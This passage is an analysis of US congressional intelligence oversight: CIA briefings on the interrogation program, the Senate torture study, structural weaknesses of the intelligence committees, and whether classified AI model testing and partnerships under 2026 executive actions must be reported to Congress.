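Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, proposed a full investigation in February 2005. A CIA official wrote that Rockefeller was "convinced that we're hiding stuff from him" and that the agency planned a detailed briefing to "shut Rockefeller up." In April the committee's majority declined to investigate, passing up a chance to look for the large amount of information the CIA had withheld by then.

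The CIA gave several briefings when it needed something from Congress. A CIA lawyer wrote in July 2004 that the "only reason" to notify the leaders about one new prisoner was to raise the need for renewed legal and policy support. The agency also gave selected reporters classified information about the program before it had briefed the full committees, which makes it hard to defend keeping most committee members uninformed for the sake of secrecy.

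### Statements that CIA records contradict

The next table compares what the Senate committee was told with CIA records. It draws on the study and on a speech by the committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*. The 2007 testimony appears in emptywheel's *Michael Hayden Lied to SSCI on April 12, 2007* (2010).

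| What officials said | What the committee found in the records |
|---|---|
| February 2003: the techniques had been important in getting two prisoners to reveal ongoing terrorist operations. | Both had provided significant information before the CIA used the techniques. Neither supplied actionable intelligence about ongoing plots. |
| May 2004: CIA interrogations were nothing like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a US military prison in Iraq. | At one CIA prison, guards kept people shackled in total darkness with loud noise and a bucket for waste. A man chained to the floor there died, probably of hypothermia. |
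| March 2005: the CIA carefully screened everyone who might have contact with prisoners. | Some of the people involved had known histories of violence or abuse. |
| March 2006: Khalid al-Masri, a former prisoner, had links to al-Qaeda. | CIA officers who questioned him had quickly concluded that he was not a terrorist. |
| March 2006: the CIA did not combine waterboarding with other techniques. | Interrogators used several techniques together, including on Abu Zubaydah. |
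| April 2007: the FBI and CIA had questioned Abu Zubaydah "unsuccessfully" with established methods. | He provided the key information that the CIA credited to the techniques before interrogators used them. |

In its formal response to the study, the CIA (2013) denied deliberately misleading Congress but admitted that some of its statements had been inaccurate. In a passage quoted by The Black Vault, a site that publishes declassified documents, the agency said it "cannot vouch for every individual statement" made over the years.

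The dissenting Republicans, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014), argued in *Minority Views* that the study gave a "false impression" of an agency actively misleading policymakers. They said Abu Zubaydah had provided useful intelligence after "aggressive" questioning in April and August 2002, and that this intelligence helped lead to the capture of Ramzi bin al-Shibh, an al-Qaeda member, that September. The disagreement between the two sides is partly about when the harsh treatment began. If it began in April, some of the information that the Democrats count as given before the techniques were used might count as given afterward.

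The Republicans also objected that the committee had not interviewed any CIA officials. This is a good objection to claims about intent, because documents can prove a statement false without showing that the speaker knew it was false. But intent is fairly clear in some cases, such as when officials discussed how to avoid Graham's questions.

The Republicans, quoted by emptywheel, explained the late first briefing by saying that the techniques came into use during Congress's August recess. The recess could explain a few weeks' delay after August 1, but not why the CIA told the committees' leaders nothing in July, when it was asking the Justice Department to approve the techniques.

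The CIA also misreported what members had told it. In July 2007 the Justice Department wrote a legal opinion defending six of the techniques. Relying on the agency, the department said that no member had called for an end to the program or objected to those techniques in the private briefings. According to the CIA's own records, Senator John McCain had told officials in September 2006 that he considered waterboarding and sleep deprivation torture. When one CIA officer asked another whether McCain was on board, the other replied, "not totally." Feinstein had also written to Hayden that month that she could not understand why the CIA needed the program. The Bush administration had made a similar claim of consent about the surveillance briefings, but internal messages contradicted the claim about interrogation.

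### Pelosi's briefing and Graham's notebooks

In 2009 the Obama administration released the Justice Department's interrogation memos, and a political fight began over which Democrats had known about waterboarding. The main evidence was the CIA's *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009), a disputed list of 40 briefings. Its entry for September 4, 2002, describes techniques that "had been employed," including on Abu Zubaydah. Pelosi remembered being told only about methods that might be used in the future.

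The entry does not mention waterboarding, although some later entries do. Interrogators had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah the month before, so a full description of the techniques used on him would have included it. But the list does not record the briefers' words, and according to emptywheel's *The CIA’s Comedy of Briefing List Errors*, the agency did not adopt the list's name for the techniques until 2004.

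The Senate study later reported that, two days after the briefing, a CIA lawyer deleted a sentence from the draft memo about it stating that the House participants had "questioned the legality of these techniques if other countries would use them." Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's Counterterrorism Center, approved of the edited version as "short and sweet." The deleted sentence suggests that someone in the room heard enough about the methods to doubt that they were legal, which weakens the idea that the members learned little. But the deletion also supports the members' case, because it shows that the CIA removed a sign of dissent from its own record. The sentence does not settle whether the briefers said that interrogators had already used the techniques.

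Graham kept better records than most members, writing down his movements to the minute in spiral notebooks. By his account in Leopold (2009), the notebooks ruled out three briefing dates, two in April 2002 and one in September. According to Mother Jones' *Congress and CIA* (2009), the agency backed down when he confronted it. Its published list includes him only on September 27.

If the April dates had been right, the CIA could have said that it told Graham about the interrogations months before the Justice Department approved the techniques. His notebooks proved that the April meetings had not taken place, but they were less useful for establishing what was said at the one meeting that did. Graham said nobody mentioned waterboarding there, and the only official record is a one-paragraph CIA memo stating that the briefing occurred. His memory was not perfect. He told a reporter that he did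 not recall staff being present, but the CIA's list and the Senate study both place the committee's two staff directors in the room.

The list had other mistakes. *Yet Another Error in the CIA Briefing List* (emptywheel, 2009) reports that the agency conceded it had listed a Senate aide at a July 2004 briefing, though he had left his job that April. The list also puts Goss among the House members at a March 2005 briefing, when he was running the CIA, but the agency maintained that this entry was correct. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director in 2009, left it to Congress to weigh the evidence and decide what had happened.

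### Was it a covert action?

Until late 2005, the CIA usually briefed only the leaders of the intelligence committees, as it would under the Gang of Four custom for sensitive intelligence gathering. Interrogation arguably counts as intelligence gathering under the law, since its purpose is to obtain information.

The evidence that the program was a covert action seems stronger. The CIA's power to detain people came from a covert action document, and the agency hid the US role in running the prisons. Both the Senate study and the dissenting Republicans describe the program as covert action. In a November 2002 email about the Senate committee's quarterly briefing on covert action, a CIA lawyer wrote that the full committee would not hear about the "nature and scope" of the interrogations.

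Bush's original authorization covered detention but not interrogation, so the interrogation techniques were a drastic new step within an existing program, as the mining of Nicaragua's harbors had been. By 2002 the law required notice of significant changes, and waterboarding seems clearly to have been one.

If the program was a covert action, even a restricted notice should have gone to the whole Gang of Eight, including the party leaders. The first party leader on the CIA's list is Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist, who appears in October 2005. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, appears only on September 6, 2006, and House Speaker Dennis Hastert does not appear at all. Limiting notice was Bush's decision to make, but CIA records contain no sign that agency officers briefed him on the specific techniques before April 2006. If those records are complete, he may never have decided who in Congress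 should hear about the techniques.

The timing was also wrong. As emptywheel points out, once the CIA withdrew its claim to have briefed four members in April 2002, it could not say it had told even that small group about a covert operation before September.

Calling the program intelligence gathering would help the CIA's case only a little, because the agency would still have had to inform both committees. The "due regard" exception could reasonably have covered the names of the countries hosting the prisons, but it is a poor basis for hiding the techniques from most committee members for four years.

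### How the committee found out

In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of the interrogations of two prisoners. Agency lawyers had worried in 2005 that a proposed independent commission on the treatment of prisoners would discover the tapes. The Senate rejected the commission on November 8, 2005, and the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day.

Hayden told CIA employees that the agency had told Congress in 2003 about the tapes and its plan to destroy them. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee, replied that his committee did not learn the tapes had been destroyed until March 2007, according to Truthdig's *Congress Summons CIA Director*. Both statements could be true, because the 2003 notice described a plan and may not have reached the whole committee. According to the CIA's list, officials told two House members, Goss and Harman, in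 February 2003 that the agency would destroy the tapes after an internal review.

At a Senate hearing on December 11, Hayden said that CIA cables adequately described the taped interrogations, and he offered to let the committee read the cables. Four staff members, two from each party, read them and found accounts of brutal, round-the-clock treatment that differed sharply from Hayden's testimony. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole program.

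A small team led by Daniel Jones, a committee staff member, spent more than three years on research, reviewed over 6.3 million pages of CIA material, and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages with 38,000 footnotes. The Republicans stopped taking part in 2009 after the Justice Department expanded a criminal investigation of the interrogations. Potential witnesses then faced legal risks, and the CIA would not instruct its employees to give interviews, so the investigators relied on documents and on earlier interviews by the agency's inspector general. Chambliss and colleagues note that the Justice Department closed its investigation in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved its report, and that the committee still did not call the witnesses. They also cite a CIA estimate that the study had cost taxpayers more than $40 million.

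The CIA had insisted that committee staff read its documents at a building it leased, not in the committee's offices. There they found an internal CIA summary of the same material, known as the Panetta Review. In early 2014 the agency searched the committee's part of the shared computer network to learn how staff had obtained it. Feinstein accused the CIA of violating the separation of powers. CIA Director John Brennan rejected this, but in July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. The dissenting Republicans said alleged misconduct by CIA employees and Democratic staff had marred the study.

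The committee approved the report by 9 votes to 6 in December 2012, but publication took two more years. In April 2014 it voted to release the summary, by 12 to 3 according to Feinstein or 11 to 3 according to Chambliss and colleagues. The administration returned a version that August with 15 percent of the text blacked out. Senator Carl Levin complained that some of the hidden information was already public, according to The Nation's *Senators to Obama*. After four more months of negotiations, the public version appeared on December 9 with about 7 percent still blacked out.

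The full report remained classified. In 2017 Richard Burr, one of the dissenters and by then the committee's chairman, had his staff retrieve copies from executive agencies. Democrats accused him of trying to "erase history," according to MPR News' *Democrats upset as agencies return copies of torture report* (2017). Burr said courts had ruled that the report belonged to Congress and was not subject to public records requests.

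### What a full committee could do

Telling more members about the program made a difference. For four years the briefed leaders had asked questions without changing the program much. After the full committees learned of the techniques in September 2006, several senators wrote to Hayden objecting to them. By February 2008 both chambers had passed a bill limiting the CIA to interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed it in March.

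Expert staff might have helped much earlier. In 1989 the CIA told the Senate committee in a letter that inhumane techniques "will probably result in false answers." A staff member who knew the committee's files could have asked in 2002 why the agency had changed its position.

Briefing every member did not ensure that they received accurate information. Hayden's briefings to the full committee in 2006 and 2007 contained errors that members could hardly have detected until their staff read the cables. The staff got access to the cables only after a newspaper revealed that the interrogation tapes had been destroyed. Members also had to want an investigation, and the committee had refused one in 2005.

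By the time the committee finished its study, President Obama had ended the program. The dissenters criticized the report for coming too late to guide policy and for making no recommendations. The report still gave the public a detailed account that restricted briefings could not have produced, and it led the CIA to admit that it had mismanaged the program and detained people it should not have.

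Congress has seldom attempted anything similar. Rockefeller, in *Additional Views*, called the study the most in-depth oversight the committee had ever undertaken. The Daily Herald reported at the time that neither intelligence committee had examined the CIA's drone strikes in the same way. Committee staff could watch videos of the strikes to check the agency's claims about civilian deaths, but usually did not see the cables and other raw material behind a decision to kill someone.

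## Why is oversight weak even when nothing is withheld?

The Senate study of CIA interrogation shows what a committee can learn when its staff have years to read an agency's files. Committees seldom work that hard even on programs they know about, and secrecy alone does not explain why. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive branch briefed Congress immediately and fully on every intelligence program. She argues that the value of a briefing depends on the questions members ask, and that few members know enough to ask good ones.

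Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote the essay ten years after the September 11 attacks. She had interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to watch an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of the agency's activities on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what the agency does, and it responds when they complain. If the Agriculture Department pays farmers late, they call their representatives, who learn of the problem without inspecting anything. McCubbins and Schwartz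 thought Congress relied mostly on alarms because they were an efficient use of its time, not because it neglected oversight.

Secrecy leaves few people who would raise an alarm. In the Valdoria example, the customs clerk has every reason to keep quiet, the buyer of the missiles does not know why they went astray, and no trade association represents either of them. A CIA employee could complain or a reporter could find out, but both happen much less often than complaints from angry farmers.

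The intelligence committees therefore have to patrol for problems rather than wait for alarms. Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, estimates that alarms led to a total of about three years of intense investigation between 1975 and 2003. The rest of the time, oversight depended on the few members who chose to do it.

Some oversight work is routine. In June 2025 the House Intelligence Committee reported closed hearings on the budget requests of the FBI, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and several others (*Chairmen Scott, LaHood, Crenshaw Brief on FY26 Budget Posture Hearings*, 2025). The committee scheduled another round for April 2026. Yearly hearings let members ask about a program before anything goes wrong, but only if they have prepared.

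Congress began to conduct routine oversight of domestic policy more often in the 1970s. Loch Johnson cites research that attributes the change to voters, who wanted existing programs to work better and so gave members an incentive to take credit for improving them. Members of the intelligence committees can take little public credit for their work in closed hearings.

### Few votes and short terms

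Zegart thinks the main problem is that intelligence work does little to help members win elections. Voters seldom choose a candidate because of it, and no state depends on it as Iowa depends on farming. Michael Hayden told her that no member ever got a road paved by serving on an intelligence committee, and he called serving "an act of patriotism."

Donors also give members of Congress little encouragement to pursue oversight. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, 4 percent dealt with foreign policy, as did seven of the hundred largest campaign contributors of the previous twenty years. These figures cover foreign policy as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about intelligence. Companies that build spy satellites lobby privately, presumably for more spending rather than more scrutiny. Zegart's argument applies better to foreign operations than to surveillance of Americans,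 which privacy groups follow closely.

Members have also had less time to learn the subject. Zegart compared how many members of different committees had served for at least ten years, using directories from 1975 to 2008:

| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

Much of the gap in expertise comes from the term limits that both chambers placed on members of their intelligence committees. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics usually took up half of a member's eight years. Few members arrive with intelligence experience. Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–2011 Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency. By comparison, at least a third of the armed services committees' members have typically served in the military.

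Zegart suspects that Congress kept term limits on the intelligence committees because they let members move on to committees that do more for their constituents. She doubts that the aim was to protect members' independence from the agencies, since Congress does not limit service on the armed services committees. But long service does not guarantee scrutiny, since the senior chairmen who oversaw the CIA before 1975 scrutinized it little.

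Zegart also found that the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings in 2005, compared with 104 at Foreign Affairs. The Senate intelligence committee considered about six bills a year between 1985 and 2005, compared with 118 at Foreign Relations. The bill count is weak evidence, since the committee has a narrow jurisdiction and puts most of its legislative effort into one annual act. The hearing count is stronger evidence, but as Zegart acknowledges, it leaves out staff phone calls and other informal work. One committee aide gave her the more worrying estimate that fewer than half the members came in to read the classified material.

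### Staff and clearances

Staff could make up for some of what members do not know, but the intelligence committees have few of them. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin 2023) lists 42 people on the Senate intelligence committee's staff in 2022, compared with 52 at Armed Services and 136 at Judiciary. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen 2023) lists 35 at the House intelligence committee in 2023, compared with 56 at Armed Services. Both reports rely on telephone directories, so the numbers are approximate. The two intelligence committees' combined total of 77 is barely more than the 70 or so people they employed in the late 1970s.

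The House committee has had more money in recent years. The Intercept's *Congress to Get More Money to Scrutinize Government Surveillance and Spies* (2017) reported a planned 31 percent increase that would bring the committee's budget to $6.1 million. For 2025, a House resolution proposed about $9.5 million, according to LegisTrack's *Providing amounts for the expenses of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2025). The committee's staff grew from 24 in 2015 to 42 in 2019 before shrinking again.

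The directories do not show how many of these people are engineers or computer scientists. Congress could get technical help from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency, but intelligence agencies and the Justice Department kept the GAO from auditing the CIA and many other agencies for more than forty years. A 2010 law affirmed that the GAO could examine these agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* notes that the Director of National Intelligence then issued a directive promising cooperation except on "intelligence capabilities and activities." That exception could cover most of what an auditor would want to see.

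Members' own aides face tighter limits. Much of the intelligence committees' work involves sensitive compartmented information (SCI), classified material that requires special access in addition to a clearance. Under the current rules, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), representatives and senators can each have two aides with clearances, and senators on certain committees can have a third. In the House, none of these aides can have access to SCI, even if they also work part-time for a committee.

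The Senate has relaxed its rule so that every senator can now have an aide with SCI access, according to *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026) by AGI, an advocacy group. In 2020, only 37 of the 100 senators had one, according to Senator Chris Murphy, whom Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push* cites. AGI urges the House to make the same change. It argues that extending SCI access would not raise the cost of processing clearances, because the background investigation is the same as for top secret. It adds that congressional staff can wait a year or more for a clearance.

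The House rule affects even members of the intelligence committee, who must depend on the committee's staff. In The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Pushes for Staff Access to Classified Information* (2016), Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists says this makes members less independent. He adds that it leads them to hire almost exclusively former agency employees, who already have clearances.

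Staff hired from the agencies know how the agencies work and may find it easier to get answers from officials, many of whom deeply distrust Congress, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019). But these staff may also share their old colleagues' assumptions about what is normal.

### Who controls the money

Congress funds agencies in two steps. An authorization act approves programs and sets spending limits, and an appropriations act provides the money. The intelligence committees write the authorization act for intelligence. The defense subcommittees of the two Appropriations Committees handle most intelligence appropriations, because most intelligence spending is in the defense budget.

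An agency that loses an argument with the intelligence committees can take its case to the appropriators. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House intelligence committee in the 1980s, said that agencies "frequently, continually bypassed" him this way. Committees in other areas of government can object publicly when appropriators revive a program they wanted to end, but members of the intelligence committees can rarely do that without revealing secrets.

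In 2004, Jay Rockefeller told the Senate that its intelligence committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to end a classified program he considered wasteful, and that the Appropriations Committees had overruled it. The *New York Times* identified the program as a satellite that could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. Its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The appropriators may have had good reasons to keep it, but the public could not hear those reasons.

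The appropriators have little time for such disputes. For fiscal year 2010, the Senate's defense subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion, or about $91 billion per staff member. The median for the Senate's appropriations subcommittees was about $25 billion. Kit Bond, then the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman, said the subcommittee usually went through the entire intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes."

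### Scandal and reform

The Congressional Research Service quotes an observer who describes oversight as routine and not very energetic until a "shock to the system" makes members investigate. He counts five such shocks:

- the domestic spying that led to the Church Committee;
- Iran-Contra;
- the discovery in 1994 that CIA officer Aldrich Ames was spying for Russia;
- the September 11 attacks;
- the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

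Johnson describes a similar pattern. After the Church Committee, members and officials tried to build a partnership, which Iran-Contra broke. Relations recovered under later CIA directors, but party conflict damaged them again in the 1990s. After September 11 the two committees investigated the attacks together, but in Johnson's view they were reluctant to push for major reforms and mostly rallied behind the agencies. When leaks led to an inquiry into the joint committee, its members let the FBI investigate them, even though the FBI was one of the agencies they were supposed to be examining.

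Congress ends up examining one failure closely while other problems develop unnoticed. Investigations of past failures can still lead to changes that prevent a repeat, as the 1991 law on findings probably did.

The independent commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in its 2004 report. It warned that "tinkering with the existing structure" would not be enough. Congress has adopted some of its recommendations, mostly in the Senate:

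| The 9/11 Commission's recommendation | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Create a joint committee of both chambers, or let the intelligence committees appropriate money as well as authorize it | Neither adopted; the Senate rejected combined powers by 73 votes to 24 |
| End limits on how long members can serve | The Senate ended its limit in 2004; the House still had an eight-year limit in 2018 |
| Give the majority no more than one extra seat | The Senate requires this; the House had not adopted it by 2018 |
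| Create a subcommittee for oversight | The Senate created one |
| Separate the intelligence appropriation from the defense budget | Not adopted |
| Publish the total intelligence budget | Since 2007, the Director of National Intelligence has had to publish the total for national programs, but not for military intelligence |

The Senate's 2004 resolution also provided money for an aide to represent each member on the intelligence committee's staff. It called for an appropriations subcommittee on intelligence, but the Senate never created one. In 2007 the House created a panel of appropriators and intelligence committee members that could recommend spending but not decide it. The House abolished it four years later and let three appropriators attend the intelligence committee's hearings instead.

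Zegart blames the failure of the larger reforms on members protecting their power. In the 73–24 vote, the only member of the Senate Appropriations Committee who supported moving its intelligence powers to the intelligence committee was Mike DeWine of Ohio, who sat on both.

Opponents of combined powers also argue on principle that two committees can check each other, while one committee with full control might become too close to the agencies. Congress had this problem with its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the 9/11 Commission took as its model. The committee was one of the most powerful in Congress, but it helped shape atomic energy policy while also overseeing the agency that carried it out. Congress abolished it in 1977, partly because of this conflict of interest.

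### A president of the same party

Zegart expected little improvement when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, because members of both parties want to win reelection and protect their committees' powers. Those incentives may explain why oversight is generally weak. Party loyalty seems to have more effect on whom the committees challenge than on this general weakness.

One of Johnson's examples is Porter Goss, the Republican chairman of the House committee, who criticized the Clinton administration for neglecting intelligence and became more of an advocate for the agencies once Bush took office. But the September 11 attacks, which came less than eight months into Bush's term, could also explain the change.

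President Trump's first term offers a better comparison. In 2017 Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, and both intelligence committees were investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Devin Nunes, the House chairman, apologized to his committee after taking information about surveillance to the White House. The House inquiry split along party lines, while the Senate committee, under Richard Burr, published several reports with support from both parties. Its less partisan design probably helped.

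Oversight also depends on who chairs the committees. Johnson rates five of the first nine Senate chairmen and four of the first eight House chairmen as strong overseers, including members of both parties. Their motives varied. Richard Shelby, a Republican from Alabama, did little at first, according to a senior aide. By Johnson's account, he turned to oversight "with a vengeance" after the CIA's director failed to invite him to a ceremony naming the agency's headquarters.

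MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that congressional committees in general spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. They suggest that policy goals shape this monitoring even when one party controls both branches. A committee that supports a president's goals may still want to know whether an agency is achieving them, but it has less reason to look for violations that would embarrass him.

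The Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee has openly aligned itself with President Trump's goals in his second term. When the committee approved its authorization bill in September 2025, it announced that the legislation "delivers on President Trump's agenda" (House Intelligence Committee, 2025). If the committee found something seriously wrong, its majority would have to criticize an administration whose agenda it had publicly supported. The press release does not prove that members asked easy questions in closed hearings.

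### Successes nobody can see

The committees' defenders argue that outsiders hear about the failures and miss the successes. The committees produce regular work. In 2025 both approved authorization bills for the coming year, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) included minority views. Some of their objections succeed. A committee aide told Zegart in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs in five years and that two had ended. The aide added that they had been funded by Congress for "longer than they should have been."

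Officials may also drop an idea because they expect trouble. Zegart found that some of them call this "the threat of the green felt table," after the tables at which witnesses testify. The Congressional Research Service quotes Snider's argument that the committees could predict the public's reaction to a secret program better than an administration's own advisers could, which gives a president a reason to listen to them.

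This claim can be partly tested. *Tip-Toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, an academic article, uses the published record of debates to compare congressional attention to covert action with secret US attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. It concludes that attention constrained presidents by making such operations more politically damaging and riskier to carry out. It also finds that this effect did not depend on formal rules or party disputes.

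That is good evidence that Congress can restrain covert action, but it says less about the intelligence committees, because published debates leave out what a chairman told the CIA's director privately. If attention mattered regardless of the formal rules, public anger may also deserve more credit than the notification laws.

The committees' private influence is harder to measure, because abandoned operations seldom become public and most accounts of them come from people who took part. Historians can check some of these accounts when the files are released, often decades later. The hidden record also contains failures, so it may be no better than the public one. Until 2005, for example, the public did not know that the briefed members had failed to stop the NSA's warrantless surveillance. The committees could provide better evidence by publishing, several years later, how many operations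 they objected to and how many of those the president then changed or dropped.

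## Would a classified AI partnership have to be reported to the committees?

If an intelligence agency does classified work with an AI company, the law probably requires it to keep both intelligence committees informed. The stricter rules for covert action would seldom apply, because developing or testing a model inside the United States is not a covert action. The president would not have to sign a finding or notify Congress before the work began. Other departments also run AI programs with classified parts, and those departments report to other committees.

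In a classified AI partnership, an AI company and the government develop, test or use models under classified rules or with classified results. Most of these partnerships involve frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security Departments 60 days to set up a way of examining powerful models before their release. The process works like this:

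1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting White House and other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
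5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Companies take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps if major developers decline. They may not feel entirely free to decline, since according to the same report the administration had required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

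The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Homeland Security Department. The clearinghouse's job is to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

The order does not mention notice to Congress. Agencies must still give any notice the law requires, because the order directs them to act consistently with applicable law.

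The White House said in August that it had finished the framework for voluntary access on time, but refused to publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4.

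People briefed on the meetings disclosed some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not let others download them. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several offices would carry out the review, which makes it harder to say which committee should oversee it.

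Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the work "can be seen and questioned." Her proposal would probably change which committees hear about the reviews, but it would not necessarily make the results public, because civilian agencies can also do classified work.

### Testing by the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing will take place in classified environments.

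According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI made its first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies also supply versions with reduced safety guardrails, so testers can see what a model could do if someone removed them.

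CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is not in the intelligence community, so it does not have to tell the intelligence committees about its tests. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee oversee CAISI's parent agency. These committees can ask questions, hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but the intelligence laws do not entitle them to be kept fully and currently informed. If the NSA helped with a test, it might have to report its own part.

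### Military and intelligence use

On June 5, 2026, three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies across the military and intelligence agencies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service quotes the memorandum's instruction to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals."

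The memorandum assigns work to the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, so the director had 15 days, until June 20, to notify the intelligence committees. This notice requirement covers the president's instructions but does not require separate notice of each partnership that follows.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2 to 1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The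 company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Congress and the public learned from the dispute which uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open. The notification rules would not necessarily have revealed this, and a company that accepted the government's terms would have had little reason to publicize them.

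### Why testing a model is not a covert action

A covert action must be intended to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US role. If NSA staff in Maryland test whether an unreleased model can break into computers, the test is not a covert action, even if it is secret, because it does nothing to a foreign country. The same is true if the NSA and a company build a model together, or if the government runs a classified weapons test.

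There are good reasons not to require a finding for a model test. A finding makes the president take responsibility for secretly interfering in another country, which could get people killed or damage relations with allies. A model test has no such immediate consequences. The government may also have to run many tests, and a president who signed a finding for each one would probably stop reading them closely.

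That leaves section 3092, which requires agencies to report other intelligence activities. The NSA could argue that benchmarking is not an intelligence activity, because the agency also protects government networks and testing an American company's product gathers no information about a foreign power. This argument is not absurd, since the statute barely defines "intelligence activity."

The case for notice seems stronger. An intelligence agency runs the tests and could learn from them which models would be useful for spying. Directive 112, the guidance on what agencies must report, also lists significant activities the president has specifically ordered, and Trump ordered this one in writing. But the NSA's director would decide whether the tests were significant enough for a written notice. The committees could request material about the tests without waiting for a notice.

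Section 3092 is stricter than the covert action rules in one respect, because it has no option to notify only eight members. If testing is an intelligence activity, every member of both committees should be able to learn about it. Officials could still brief only the Gang of Four, as they have for other intelligence programs, and they would not need the written reasons or 180-day review that a Gang of Eight notice requires.

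The table applies these rules to the public descriptions of each kind of work. Agency lawyers might classify some of it differently.

| Activity | Agency | Likely legal category | Committees that hear | Notice owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmarks and designation of covered models | NSA, with others | Intelligence activity other than covert action, though the NSA could dispute this | Both intelligence committees | Fully and currently informed; written notice if the NSA's director considers the activity significant |
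| Early access to unreleased models | Several offices | Depends on the office | Intelligence committees for the NSA's part; other committees for the rest | Same as above for the NSA; otherwise mostly on request |
| Tests under the Commerce agreements | CAISI | Civilian technical work | House Science and Senate Commerce | No notice under the intelligence laws; answers on request |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Cybersecurity, unless the NSA uses a flaw for spying | Committees overseeing each department; intelligence committees if the NSA uses a flaw | Mostly on request; section 3092 for spying |
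| Analysts' use of a commercial model | CIA, NSA and other intelligence agencies | Intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees | Fully and currently informed; written notice only if significant |
| Military use of a commercial model | Defense Department | Title 10 military activity | Armed Services and Appropriations Committees | Budget documents; notice within 48 hours of some cyber operations and of operations to kill or capture a particular person |
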